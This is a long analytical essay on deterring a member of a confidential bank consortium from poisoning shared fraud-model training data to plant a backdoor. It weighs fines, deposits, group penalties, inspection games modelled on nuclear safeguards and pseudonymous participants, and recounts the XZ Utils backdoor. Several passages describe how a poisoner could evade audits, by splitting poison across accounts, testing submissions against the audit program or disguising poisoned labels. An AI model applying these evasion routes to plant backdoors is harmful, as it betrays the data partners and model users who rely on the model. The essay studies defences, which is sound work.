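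A bank's reputation can also suffer before anyone has proved anything. In the earlier arithmetic, the banks notice poison and trace it to Bank C with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but they complete the punishment with a probability of only 0.30. If the news leaks as soon as they have traced the records, a reputational loss of 5 million costs a poisoner 2.1 million on average instead of 1.5 million. Leaks would also hurt wrongly accused banks, and the consortium can't bring back lost customers the way it can refund a mistaken fine. Publishing only after a final decision protects honest members but gives up some deterrence.

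### Damages and the limit of a member's assets

The other banks could also sue. If the backdoor has cost them 4.5 million euros, damages would compensate them for that loss, whereas expelling Bank C would only add to it.

However, 4.5 million is too little to deter poisoning. Multiplied by a q of 0.30, it comes to 1.35 million, which is less than the 2 million in fees. Courts normally award only what the victims lost, with nothing added to make up for the poisoners who escaped. The contract could fix a higher sum in advance, but the UK Supreme Court held in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015) that such a sum is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. The banks would therefore need to explain why a sum well above their losses is reasonable. If they claim actual losses instead, they have to show which missed frauds the backdoor caused.

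A member can't pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986) analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause takes too little care, because any loss beyond those assets falls on somebody else. If A stands for a member's assets, a monetary penalty deters poisoning only when

b ≤ q × (the smaller of S and A).

If a start-up with assets of 1 million euros joins the consortium and q is 0.30, the threat of a penalty deters it only from gains of up to 0.3 million, whether the penalty is 7 million or 70 million. A large bank can pay, but it may have joined through a subsidiary with little money of its own, so the contract should make the parent company liable too. Insurance could cover losses from a member's carelessness, but insurers generally don't cover deliberate wrongdoing.

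#### Terms in a published model contract

Contracts between members of confidential data consortia are hard to find in public, but DESCA, a model agreement that many EU-funded research consortia adapt, is a useful comparison. It gives a member that breaches the agreement 30 days to remedy the breach. If the breach is substantial and the member doesn't or can't remedy it, the members' general assembly may end its participation. The expelled member also loses its rights to use the others' results, which addresses the problem of members keeping what they have received.

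DESCA's terms on financial liability are milder. Members normally owe each other nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits, and the model text caps each member's other liability at once or twice its share of the project's costs. These limits don't apply to damage that a member causes deliberately or through gross negligence. Members also don't warrant that the information they supply is fit for its purpose, and anyone who uses it does so at their own risk.

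These terms are sensible for research partners who trust each other, but they would suit Bank C. To recover their full losses, the other banks would have to prove that it acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A careless bank would owe little, so a poisoner would also owe little if its actions looked like carelessness.

### Deposits

A deposit avoids some of these problems, because the consortium already holds the money, so it doesn't have to sue or worry about whether the member can pay. But replacing a fine of 7.1 million requires each of the ten banks to deposit 7.1 million. If a bank could earn 3 percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, the deposit costs it about 0.21 million a year. The start-up with 1 million couldn't join, even if it was honest.

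The consortium must also hold each deposit for as long as a backdoor might be discovered. It needs evidence to justify keeping a deposit, and that evidence is much easier to get for some kinds of misconduct than for others.

#### Skipped work

*TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang and Muhr, 2021) uses deposits to stop members from faking their share of the computation. Each member trains on its own computer, outside the TEE, which is faster. At each stage, it submits a hash that binds it to its results. A monitoring program inside the TEE then repeats a few randomly chosen operations. If a result is wrong, the member loses its deposit and its place in the group.

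If c is the cost of computing one stage honestly and the monitor repeats p operations, with p at least 2, the deposit has to be at least

c / (1 − e^(−(p − 1))).

With two tests, this comes to about 1.6 × c. For example, a member that fakes half of its operations saves 0.5 × c. There is about a 3/4 chance that at least one of the tests hits a faked operation, so the member loses about 1.2 × c on average. The tests are also quick. For the largest input in one of Zhang and Muhr's experiments, the monitor took 360 microseconds, while running the whole operation inside the TEE took almost 77,000.

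Such a small deposit is enough because the cheat saves only the cost of some computing time. The proof is also exact, since a repeated calculation either gives the same result or doesn't. Neither is true of poisoning. Bank C stands to gain 2 million euros, and repeating its calculations would reveal nothing because it does them all correctly. Zhang and Muhr do have the monitor reject any record without a valid signature from an authorised person, such as a doctor who signs a medical record. That stops a member from inventing records only if somebody else signs them, and Bank C would sign its own.

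#### Planted backdoors

*BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) describes a federated learning system designed to make poisoners forfeit their deposits. It stores each member's changes to the model on a private blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can alter, and their hashes on a public one. Any member can accuse another, even after training has ended. If a check confirms the accusation, the other members share the culprit's deposit; otherwise, the accuser loses its own.

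The system can prove that a member's stored changes don't match the hash it published. Proving that the member planted a backdoor is harder. The investigator needs to know the trigger, which inputs it affects and what the model mistakes them for. The investigator replays the training to find the rounds in which the backdoor grew stronger, identifies the parameters that matter most to the backdoor in those rounds, and measures how far each member moved them. The members that moved them furthest become the suspects, and the investigator has to assume how many culprits there are. Because this evidence is statistical, an honest member with unusual data, such as Bank J, could also become a suspect.

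The rule for accusers discourages reckless accusations, perhaps too strongly. Suppose each of ten banks has lodged a deposit D, and Bank H thinks an accusation would succeed with probability p. If it succeeds, Bank H receives a ninth of Bank C's deposit. If it fails, Bank H loses its own. The accusation pays on average only if

p × D/9 > (1 − p) × D, which means p > 0.9.

Bank H might accept worse odds to get rid of the backdoor, but it would do better if another bank took the risk. Desai and colleagues' scheme also returns the deposits once the model is finished, so there is nothing left to confiscate if the backdoor is discovered later.

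#### False reward records

Liang, Hua and colleagues' *SettleFL* (2026) addresses a narrower problem. The party that runs the training decides what reward each member has earned, and SettleFL prevents it from secretly changing the figures or withholding the money. The system publishes a hash of the reward table after every round. One version also attaches a cryptographic proof that the table follows correctly from the previous one. In the cheaper version, members can challenge a table within a fixed period, and whoever is wrong pays a penalty. Liang and colleagues ran the system with up to 800 participants and settled 50 rounds of rewards on a public test network for about four dollars.

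These systems leave open how to judge what a contribution is worth. If the organiser decides to reward Bank C for poisoned records, SettleFL pays the reward as instructed. Over six years, this line of work has made penalties cheaper and more reliable to carry out, but it has done much less to identify who deserves them.

Even the narrower guarantee has a gap. The cheaper version needs members to check the tables, and Liang and colleagues argue that checking is worthwhile if the reward for catching a dishonest organiser exceeds the cost of a challenge. But their proof credits members with that reward even when the organiser is honest. If an honest organiser means no reward, members who trust the organiser expect only the cost of checking and have a reason to stop.

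#### What no deposit can achieve

In *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, Schwartzbach (2021) proved that payments can create any desired set of incentives only if the evidence essentially reveals everything that happened. Deterring one particular act takes less evidence, because the act only has to make punishment more likely. But if carelessness and poisoning leave exactly the same evidence, every payment rule treats them alike on average, however large the deposit.

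He also showed that the largest penalty must grow in proportion to the safety margin, which is how much worse off cheating must leave a member. When a consortium uses one of the covert-security protocols with deterrence factor ε, deposits of the order of 1 + (margin/ε) are enough. Halving ε, the chance of catching a cheat, therefore nearly doubles the required deposit when the margin is large.

### Penalties for the whole group

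Sometimes the banks may be certain that the model has a backdoor but unable to tell who planted it. They could then punish everybody.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies penalties for a whole team when nobody can observe how hard each member works. If the team misses its target, every member loses their pay, so each has a reason to do their part. The money has to leave the team, because if the ten banks forfeited their deposits and then divided them equally, each would get its own money back.

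Suppose an alarm goes off with a probability of 0.6 if a bank has poisoned the data and 0.05 if nobody has. A group penalty then deters a gain of 2 million if each bank forfeits at least

2 / (0.6 − 0.05) = 3.6 million.

A collective penalty needs to be only about half of the 7.1 million that an individual penalty requires, because the consortium doesn't have to trace the poison or prove intent. But false alarms cost every honest bank an average of 0.18 million a round. When an alarm is correct and a bank has poisoned the data, the nine innocent banks lose about 33 million in total.

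Besides being unfair, this gives members a reason to hide the problem. If Bank H notices a suspicious pattern in its losses, reporting it could cost the bank 3.6 million, so it may prefer to stop using the model and say nothing. The chance of an alarm then falls below 0.6, and the penalty no longer deters poisoning. A program inside the TEE could raise some alarms automatically, but it would miss problems that only the victims can see.

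The banks could also suspend the joint model for everyone, much as some cartels abandon their agreement for a while. Green and Porter (1984) modelled this in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. The firms in their model can see the market price but not how much their rivals sell. Whenever the price falls below a certain level, they all compete for a fixed period before they cooperate again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and the price falls only because demand is weak. The firms must still carry out the price war, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

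This would be very expensive for the banks. With the same alarm and a membership value of 1 million a year, the suspension would have to begin the next year and last five years to deter Bank C. Over those five years, a bank with no other fraud model would lose 20 million in savings, possibly because of a false alarm. The banks could more reasonably agree to share the cost of investigating and retraining, which somebody has to pay anyway. But a share of 200,000 euros each, for example, would hardly deter Bank C with 2 million in fees at stake.

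## Random inspection and the arms control comparison

All of these penalties come after a backdoor has started to cost the banks money. Arms control inspectors try to catch a violator while it is still preparing, so that other countries can react before it has a weapon. The consortium could similarly audit members' records before training. If an audit catches Bank C then, the poison never reaches the model, and Bank C is penalized and also loses the merchants' fees.

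### How much, and how soon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 2022 glossary says these checks, called safeguards, deter states "through the risk of early detection". To plan safeguards, the agency must decide how much missing material matters and how quickly its inspectors must detect the loss.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Timely detection depends on the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched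 uranium. Inspectors have to come more often when the conversion time is shorter. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces the numerical goals to an advisory group that offered them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning.

A training run has rough counterparts to these notions.

| Nuclear safeguards | Closest counterpart in the consortium |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The number of poisoned records that creates a working backdoor |
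| Conversion time | The time from submitting records to using the finished model |
| Abrupt diversion: taking a significant quantity at once | Submitting all the poison in one training round |
| Protracted diversion: taking small amounts that add up | Submitting a few dozen bad records in each of several rounds |

The first counterpart is a close match. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity whether a country owns 80 kg or 80 tonnes. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of documents could backdoor language models of very different sizes. In both cases, large stocks are hard to guard. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without the measurements revealing it. Three hundred invented payments are 0.03% of Bank C's million records, which is probably far below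 its ordinary rate of labelling errors.

But the plutonium figure is based on physics, while the number of records needed to create a backdoor depends on the model, the trigger and the behaviour the poisoner wants.

The consortium has a timing advantage over arms control inspectors. Its audits are in time as long as training hasn't started, and it can postpone training until they are complete.

### The inspection game

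Game theorists began analysing inspections in the 1960s for arms control and disarmament, and later applied the same models wherever inspection is mandatory (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). The simplest of these models needs only a few numbers.

Suppose an audit of one bank's submission costs 0.1 million euros and finds poison, if there is any, with probability 0.5. (The IAEA glossary happens to use the same 50% as an example, for finding gross defects in fresh fuel.) Bank C gains 2 million if its poison gets through, and pays a penalty of 8 million and gains nothing if the audit finds it. If the consortium audits a share a of all submissions, poisoning brings Bank C an average of

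(1 − 0.5a) × 2 − 0.5a × 8 = 2 − 5a.

This is zero when a is 0.4, so auditing at least 40% of submissions removes the incentive to poison. If the consortium found the poison only after Bank C had collected fees it could keep, the rate would have to be 50%. Without a penalty, even auditing every submission would not be enough, because half of the poison would get through and Bank C would lose nothing when an attempt failed.

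#### Why a bigger penalty changes nothing

If the consortium audits at random but hasn't committed to a rate, Bank C can't settle on always being honest, because the consortium would then stop auditing. As in the earlier alarm example, it can't settle on always poisoning either, because the consortium would then audit everything.

The only stable outcome lies in between. The consortium audits 40% of submissions, which leaves Bank C indifferent between poisoning and honesty. Bank C, in turn, poisons just often enough to leave the consortium indifferent about auditing. Undetected poison costs the consortium 5 million, so if Bank C poisons a share p of its submissions, an audit saves 0.5 × 5 × p on average. That equals the cost of the audit when

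p = 0.1 / (0.5 × 5) = 0.04.

Bank C therefore poisons 4% of its submissions. If all ten banks had the same incentive, about a third of training rounds would contain at least one poisoned submission.

Raising the penalty from 8 million to 18 million doesn't change how often Bank C poisons its submissions, which stays at 4%, because the penalty doesn't appear in the formula for p. With the higher penalty, an audit rate of 20% is enough to leave Bank C indifferent between poisoning and not poisoning. The consortium therefore halves its audits, and slightly more poison reaches the model.

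Each side's payoffs determine only how the other side behaves, which *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls the "strategic incentive effect". Cheaper audits therefore reduce poisoning where heavier penalties don't. If the price of an audit falls to 0.05 million, Bank C poisons only 2% of its submissions, while the audit rate stays at 40%. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) suggests that the same logic could explain why many field studies failed to find that higher punishment reduces crime. That explanation works only if inspectors inspect less when penalties rise, and a police force with fixed patrols might not.

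### Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

A consortium that kept auditing 40% of submissions after raising the penalty would stop the poisoning altogether. The consortium in the game above mistakenly adjusts its audits to what seems worthwhile at the time.

In 1966 Michael Maschler studied an inspector who publicly commits beforehand to a probability of inspection, an arrangement now called inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that in a general game of this type, the inspector commits to the same rate as before, but the other side now obeys the rules. Bank C is still indifferent at exactly 40%, but if it poisoned anyway, the consortium could announce 41%, at which poisoning loses Bank C an average of 50,000 euros.

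| Penalty and policy | Audit rate | Poisoned submissions | Poisoned submissions that reach the model | Average cost to the consortium per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €8 million, no commitment | 40% | 4% | 3.2% | €200,000 |
| €18 million, no commitment | 20% | 4% | 3.6% | €200,000 |
| €8 million, commitment | 40% | 0 | 0 | €40,000 |
| €18 million, commitment | 20% | 0 | 0 | €20,000 |

Once the consortium has committed to its audits, the same number of them leaves it with a fifth of the total loss, because it no longer suffers any poisoning. Commitment also makes the larger penalty useful, since the consortium then spends half as much on audits.

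The commitment becomes more tempting to abandon the better it works. If every bank is honest, every audit finds nothing and still costs 100,000 euros, and after several clean years somebody will propose stopping the audits. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that determines with a verifiable probability whether to inspect. A program inside a TEE could do this by waiting until all ten banks had sealed their data, drawing the submissions to audit, and blocking training until those had passed. Every bank could confirm through remote attestation that the program contained the agreed rate. This makes a promise to inspect easier to keep than a promise to punish, because a program can draw lots without judging anyone's intentions.

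Sealing the data first matters because the poisoner may try to deceive the auditor. The IAEA lists ways of concealing a diversion of nuclear material, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. The equivalent would be showing the auditor clean records while training on different ones, which the cryptographic commitment prevents.

However, the roulette wheel guarantees only how often audits happen. If the auditors save effort and find poison with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, the audit rate needed to deter Bank C rises to 67%, and an announced rate of 40% is no longer enough.

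False alarms also raise the necessary audit rate. If 2% of audits of honest submissions wrongly find poison, the rate must be just over 41%, and each honest bank loses about 66,000 euros a round on average. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied inspections with false alarms and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the inspection procedure still leads the inspected party to obey the rules.

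### A fixed number of audits

A consortium may prefer to buy a fixed number of audits, for example one per bank every four rounds. Melvin Dresher analysed this kind of limit in 1962 with a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the other side can count the inspections as they happen. The game assumes that an inspector always detects a violation if the inspection takes place in the same period.

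Under von Stengel's formulas, with Bank C's gain of 2 million and penalty of 8 million, the consortium should use its one audit with probability 1/8 in the first round. If the audit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/7 in the second round, 1/6 in the third and 1 in the fourth. Even if the consortium commits to this schedule, Bank C stays honest only until the audit is over, then poisons the next round with no risk of another audit. The audit comes before the fourth round with probability 3/8, so Bank C earns 0.75 million on average.

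Drawing lots afresh in every round works better. If audits always find poison, a 20% chance of an audit in each round is enough to deter Bank C. That averages 0.8 audits over four rounds, fewer than under the fixed schedule, and Bank C never has a safe round because past audits don't change the chance of another. The drawback is that the bill is unpredictable, since all four rounds could be audited.

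### What an audit inside a TEE can check

An auditing program inside a TEE can read the decrypted records and release only a short result, such as "pass" or the number of suspicious records. It could look for duplicates and impossible dates. It could also compare both sides of each payment between members, without showing either bank the other's records, and count the payments that appear on only one side. This would catch payments that Bank C falsely claims to have made to the other nine banks, but not invented payments between two of its own customers.

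Labels are harder to check. The program could train a trial model on the other nine banks' records and list the Bank C labels that the trial model rates least likely. Some would be poisoned, but others would be rare but correct, like many of the labels for Bank J's farmers.

To settle doubtful cases, someone has to look at the evidence behind a label, such as a customer's complaint. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could do this for a random sample. If 300 of Bank C's million records are poisoned and the auditor recognises every poisoned record in the sample, checking about 2,300 records gives a 50% chance of finding at least one. At 100,000 euros per audit, the auditor could spend about 43 euros on each record. Members would have to let an outsider see a few thousand of their records.

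These figures assume that the poisoned records are easy to recognise. Suppose instead that Bank C arranges real payments with the merchants, and the auditor recognises only one in ten of the poisoned records as false. The same sample then has about a 0.07 probability of exposing Bank C. Poisoning is then profitable even if the consortium audits every submission, unless it also raises the penalty to about 28 million.

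A clean result is correspondingly weak evidence that a submission is free of poison. If a submission has a 4% chance of being poisoned, passing an audit that finds half of all poison reduces that chance to about 2%, while passing one that finds 7% of well-hidden poison reduces it only to 3.7%.

Bank C can study the auditing program, just as it can study an open tracing tool. It can privately run the program on several versions of its poisoned data and submit one that passes. Random sampling protects better against this, because Bank C can't know which records the program will draw. But it doesn't help against records that look genuine to anyone who examines them.

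### Auditing trusted members less

A consortium that can't bind itself to an audit rate might instead build a reputation for auditing. The working paper *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models this. In every period, one party privately decides whether to deceive the other, and the other publicly decides whether to inspect. In the basic model, an inspection always reveals the truth, and a party caught deceiving is permanently excluded. Each party is unsure about the other, since the first might be a type that never deceives and the second might be a type that always inspects.

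Lukyanov finds that the inspector checks as long as the other party's reputation for honesty is below a threshold. Each clean inspection improves that reputation, so inspections taper off. The threshold rises with the temptation to deceive and falls with the cost of inspecting. The inspector's own reputation is fragile, because publicly skipping one inspection proves that it isn't the type that always inspects. An announced lottery avoids this problem, since everyone expects most submissions to go unaudited.

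He also argues that a finite, public punishment, such as a period of compulsory inspections, can sustain the same thresholds as ending the relationship. For the ten banks, auditing Bank C would cost 0.1 million per round, far less than losing its records, but it would also hurt Bank C less than expulsion. Publishing clean results more often should also reduce deception, because honest members then gain a better reputation from each audit.

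The model is untested, and the text of one lemma gives inspection costs the opposite effect from the lemma's formula. The qualitative findings are therefore safer to use than the exact thresholds.

Tapering is also risky when audits miss this much. Bank C could submit clean data for five years, or well-hidden poison that passes, and plant its main backdoor once audits have become rare. With the numbers above, the consortium could reward a good record by reducing audits from 80% to 40%, but no further.

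### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with the accounts. They also don't have to prove what missing material was for, because the standard agreement covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The IAEA explains that its inspectors therefore needn't work out where the material went. A consortium could similarly treat any payment that the other bank's records don't confirm as a breach, whatever the reason. But a wrong label creates no discrepancy in the accounts, and there is no agreed measure of data quality for deciding when a submission is bad enough to count as a violation.

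Even though nuclear material can be measured, inspectors cannot always rule out undeclared material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports on 137 states that had given inspectors wider access. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material.

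States also accept inspectors for reasons that have little to do with deterrence. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA describes the main value of safeguards as evidence that a country is keeping its promises, and deterrence as a subsidiary purpose. Elsewhere it concedes that deterrence is relevant in "very few cases, if any". Countries that let inspectors in mostly intend to comply anyway, so their good behaviour doesn't show that inspections deter cheats. Audits might likewise be worth having mainly because they reassure honest banks, even if they never deter Bank C.

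A defender of the comparison could reply that software audits are cheap and repeatable, whereas nuclear inspectors have to visit the plant. This is a good but limited reply. If an automated audit cost 1,000 euros and still found half of all poison, the violation rate without commitment would fall from 4% to 0.04%. The consortium could also audit all ten submissions for 10,000 euros a round, so it would not need to choose submissions at random.

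If Bank C stands to gain 2 million and faces a penalty of 8 million, an audit must have at least a 20% chance of finding poison to deter it, even if the consortium audits everything. A cheap program that catches well-hidden poison only 7% of the time falls short, and running it again on the same records gives the same result. A fresh random sample gives another chance to find the poison, but the consortium has to pay people to examine it. A better program next year might find what this year's missed if the consortium has kept the sealed records, but by then the banks will have been using the model for a year and Bank C will have collected its fees.

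Treaty parties are also few and known. A state caught cheating can't rejoin the treaty under another name, and in practice a licensed bank can't rejoin a consortium that way either. But if a consortium lets anyone enrol, a member that fails an audit may return under a new name in the next round.

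## Anonymous, disposable and hijacked participants

Expelling a poisoner achieves little if the same person can enrol again under another name. A penalty also does little to deter poisoning if the named member is a shell company, set up so that its owner loses nothing when it is expelled or sued. Or the penalty can fall on an honest bank whose account an intruder or employee misused. The calculations so far are mostly based on the assumption that whoever bears the penalty also decided to poison the data. This is usually reasonable for a consortium of ten licensed banks, but not for one that anyone can join.

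### When a new name costs nothing

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet, where users of auction sites and support groups could easily escape a bad record by taking a new name. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can look up the past actions taken under any name. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

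Permanent names make cooperation easy to sustain. Whoever cheats gains 1, but then loses 2 when the next partner cheats in return. If participants can change names freely, the offender takes a new one and looks like an innocent newcomer to the next partner.

The remedy is to treat every newcomer badly, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Newcomers have to cooperate while established players sometimes cheat them. If α is 0.1, so that players stay for ten periods on average, established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make a fresh start unattractive. This wastes α / (2 − α), or about 5%, of the value of full cooperation, and most of the burden falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better, provided α is below 0.3. More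 lenient rules, such as distrusting newcomers only after somebody has misbehaved, reduce the loss very little because in a large group somebody misbehaves by mistake in almost every period.

A consortium could collect dues by using a newcomer's data for a year before giving the newcomer the model. Friedman and Resnick's theory supports dues of this type, since the established members receive what the newcomer gives up. But a poisoner wants its records used in training, so it would willingly provide them. The consortium should therefore collect its dues in money, or keep newcomers' records out of training until it has examined them.

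In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) are more optimistic about anonymity. They prove that a fixed group of sufficiently patient players can cooperate fully even if nobody learns who their partners are. However, larger groups need more patience, and they consider their construction much too complicated to describe how people behave. Their result also assumes that nobody joins or leaves, so it has little bearing on an open consortium.

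### What a disposable member stands to lose

Three things can make a fresh start expensive: the deposit that a member forfeits (D), the cost of a new identity (I) and its accumulated standing (R), meaning how much better the consortium treats established members than newcomers. With a sanction probability of 0.30 and a gain of 2 million euros, and ignoring wrongful punishment, the threat deters poisoning only if

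0.30 × (D + I + R) ≥ 2, which means D + I + R ≥ 6.7.

The sum excludes the value of future membership because a member that can rejoin loses only the cost of rejoining. The table gives examples in millions of euros.

| Participant | Deposit | New identity | Standing | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins free and is trusted at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays a fee and two years of dues | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
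| Also lodges a deposit | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Lodges the same deposit but never plans to return | 5.0 | – | – | 1.5 |

The participant in the last row gains nothing from a new identity or a good reputation, so only the deposit deters it, and the deposit would have to be 6.7 million. The same is true of a shell company, because it has no assets for the other members to recover if they sue.

A poisoner can also spread its records over several accounts. If it opens five accounts with a deposit of 6.7 million each, it expects to lose less than 2 million when each account has less than a 6% chance of being punished. The chance could be that low because tracing tools do worse when the poison is split among several contributors.

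Entry fees are simpler than deposits because, as Friedman and Resnick note, no central authority has to decide when to confiscate them. But honest members never get a fee back, and a fee that deters rich members can exclude poor ones. In one of their examples, the rich care about money only a hundredth as much as the poor do. With α at 0.1, the fee has to be at least 111 to deter a rich player from cheating and returning, while a poor player can expect to earn only 10 from a lifetime of cooperation. Honest members get a deposit back, but they have to raise the money first.

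### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented case of an attacker who built a reputation under an invented name involves software rather than training data. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many versions of Linux rely on. In early 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in it that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers without logging in.

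Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch, which was harmless, to 29 October 2021. The following spring, accounts that were probably fake began complaining that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over to somebody else. Collin was running the project unpaid and struggling to keep up. By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time. Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, hiding it in files that looked like ordinary test data.

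Jia Tan's work in between was mostly real. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the account's activity from over 1,000 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages. Jia Tan mainly wrote code in 2022 and took over most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations and automated testing. Much of this work appeared to help the project.

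Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor partly by luck. He noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long and used too much processing power. He published a warning on 29 March 2024, 35 days after the backdoor went in. Some development versions of Linux already contained it, but there are no confirmed reports of widespread exploitation.

#### Who was behind it

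Investigators traced the backdoor to an account almost immediately, but they still can't identify the person behind it. Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, considers Jia Tan a likely fictitious identity. The time zones recorded with the code changes aren't conclusive because anyone can fake them, as a participant on an Openwall mailing list pointed out (2024). Przymus and Durieux couldn't establish whether another contributor, whose patch the backdoor depended on, was an accomplice or had only offered an improvement. In July 2026, FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) described the culprit as still unidentified and at large.

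No arrest or criminal charge appears to have followed. GitHub, which hosted the code, suspended Jia Tan's account, but by then it was worthless to its owner. GitHub also suspended the account of Collin, the honest maintainer, for a few days, so the penalty affected him more than the attacker.

In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) agreed with another developer that a firm attribution would probably cause a political scandal and deter others. The other developer called such an attribution "a big 'if'", and more than two years later nobody has publicly made one.

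#### Whether a good reputation deters

A participant's standing counts in the formula only if they want to keep it. An honest contributor with 500 accepted patches has a career to protect, but someone who built the same record to plant a backdoor has already done the work, and the record is useful to them only for that attack or a later one.

The effort of earning a reputation can still deter some attackers before they begin. If each patch took four hours and an hour of a programmer's time cost 100 euros (both figures are guesses), Jia Tan's 500 patches cost about 200,000 euros. That would discourage a small-time criminal but few attackers who valued secret access to a large share of the world's servers. A patient attacker can do the work needed to earn a reputation, and the project gets some useful patches from it.

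Reputation can even make an attack safer for the attacker, because people check trusted contributors less. For example, the deposit and new identity of one member in the table together cost 5.5 million. As a newcomer, that member has a 0.30 chance of punishment, so its expected loss is 0.30 × 5.5, or 1.65 million. Once it has standing worth 1.2 million, it could lose 6.7 million. But if the other members then check it less and its chance of punishment falls to 0.20, its expected loss is only 0.20 × 6.7, or 1.34 million.

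The code was public, like the Linux kernel's, so Freund could trace the problem he suspected to its source. A bank in a confidential consortium couldn't do this.

### What trust costs when nobody has a name

The economist Eric Budish has argued that trust among anonymous parties is inherently expensive. His *Trust at Scale* (2025) concerns Bitcoin, whose records depend on anonymous computer operators called miners. The miners in effect vote with computing power, and the system pays them for it. Competition between miners drives their spending up to the total payment per period, P. To rewrite the records, an attacker has to outcompute the honest miners, at a net cost of A periods' worth of that spending. An attack that would earn V is unprofitable only if

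A × P > V.

The attacker gains V once, but the system pays P in every period, whether or not anyone attacks. If outcomputing the honest miners for one period is enough (A = 1), guarding against a theft of 2 million costs more than 2 million per period, and the cost rises in proportion to the size of the theft. Threatening a known bank with a lawsuit is far cheaper, because the threat costs little as long as the bank behaves. Budish allows an exception when mining equipment has no other use and an attack would destroy its value, because the attacker then loses that investment too. However, under those conditions, someone who wants to destroy the system can do so.

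An open training consortium would get even less security for its money than Bitcoin does. Honest miners protect Bitcoin by outvoting the attacker, but a few hundred poisoned records may plant a backdoor however much honest data surrounds them, so paying more honest people to contribute wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

The usual reply to Budish is that participants can lodge a stake and forfeit it if they cheat. Some blockchains already work this way. Like the banks' deposits, a stake of 6.7 million would cost its owner only about 0.2 million a year in lost returns. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that a system can confiscate an attacker's stake without harming honest participants if messages arrive within a known time, stakeholders stay online and the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stakes. If either of the first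 two conditions fails, a large enough attacker can avoid confiscation.

This reply works for blockchains because cheating there leaves proof. If a participant signs two contradictory versions of the record, the signatures prove the violation, and a program can confiscate the stake without identifying the participant or establishing intent. A poisoned payment record doesn't contradict anything, so the consortium has the same problem of proof with stakes as with deposits.

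#### What open training projects punish

Some recent projects let strangers help train a model, although these participants mainly contribute computing power, not private records. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system used to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model in a run that anyone could register for. Gauntlet filters out participants that are unreliable or out of sync with the others, then measures how much each proposed change to the model reduces its prediction error. Participants earn tokens according to their scores over time, and a further check ensures that they don't all submit the same work.

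The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it released in 2025, partly on answers generated on outsiders' computers. Its verification method, TOPLOC, tests whether those computers ran the agreed model.

Both projects can penalise people who do no work or do it wrongly, but their checks aren't designed to establish a motive or find a hidden trigger. A change that planted a backdoor while improving the model on ordinary text could score well in Gauntlet, because the measured error would fall. Open projects that confiscate deposits for poisoned private data are hard to find.

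### When the named member is also a victim

An intruder who steals Bank D's credentials can poison the model in Bank D's name, and so can a bribed employee. The Intercept's report on XZ Utils (2024) mentions unauthorised access to a developer's system and malicious insiders as common ways to tamper with software. The consortium can rarely punish the intruder, so it has to decide how much of the penalty Bank D should bear.

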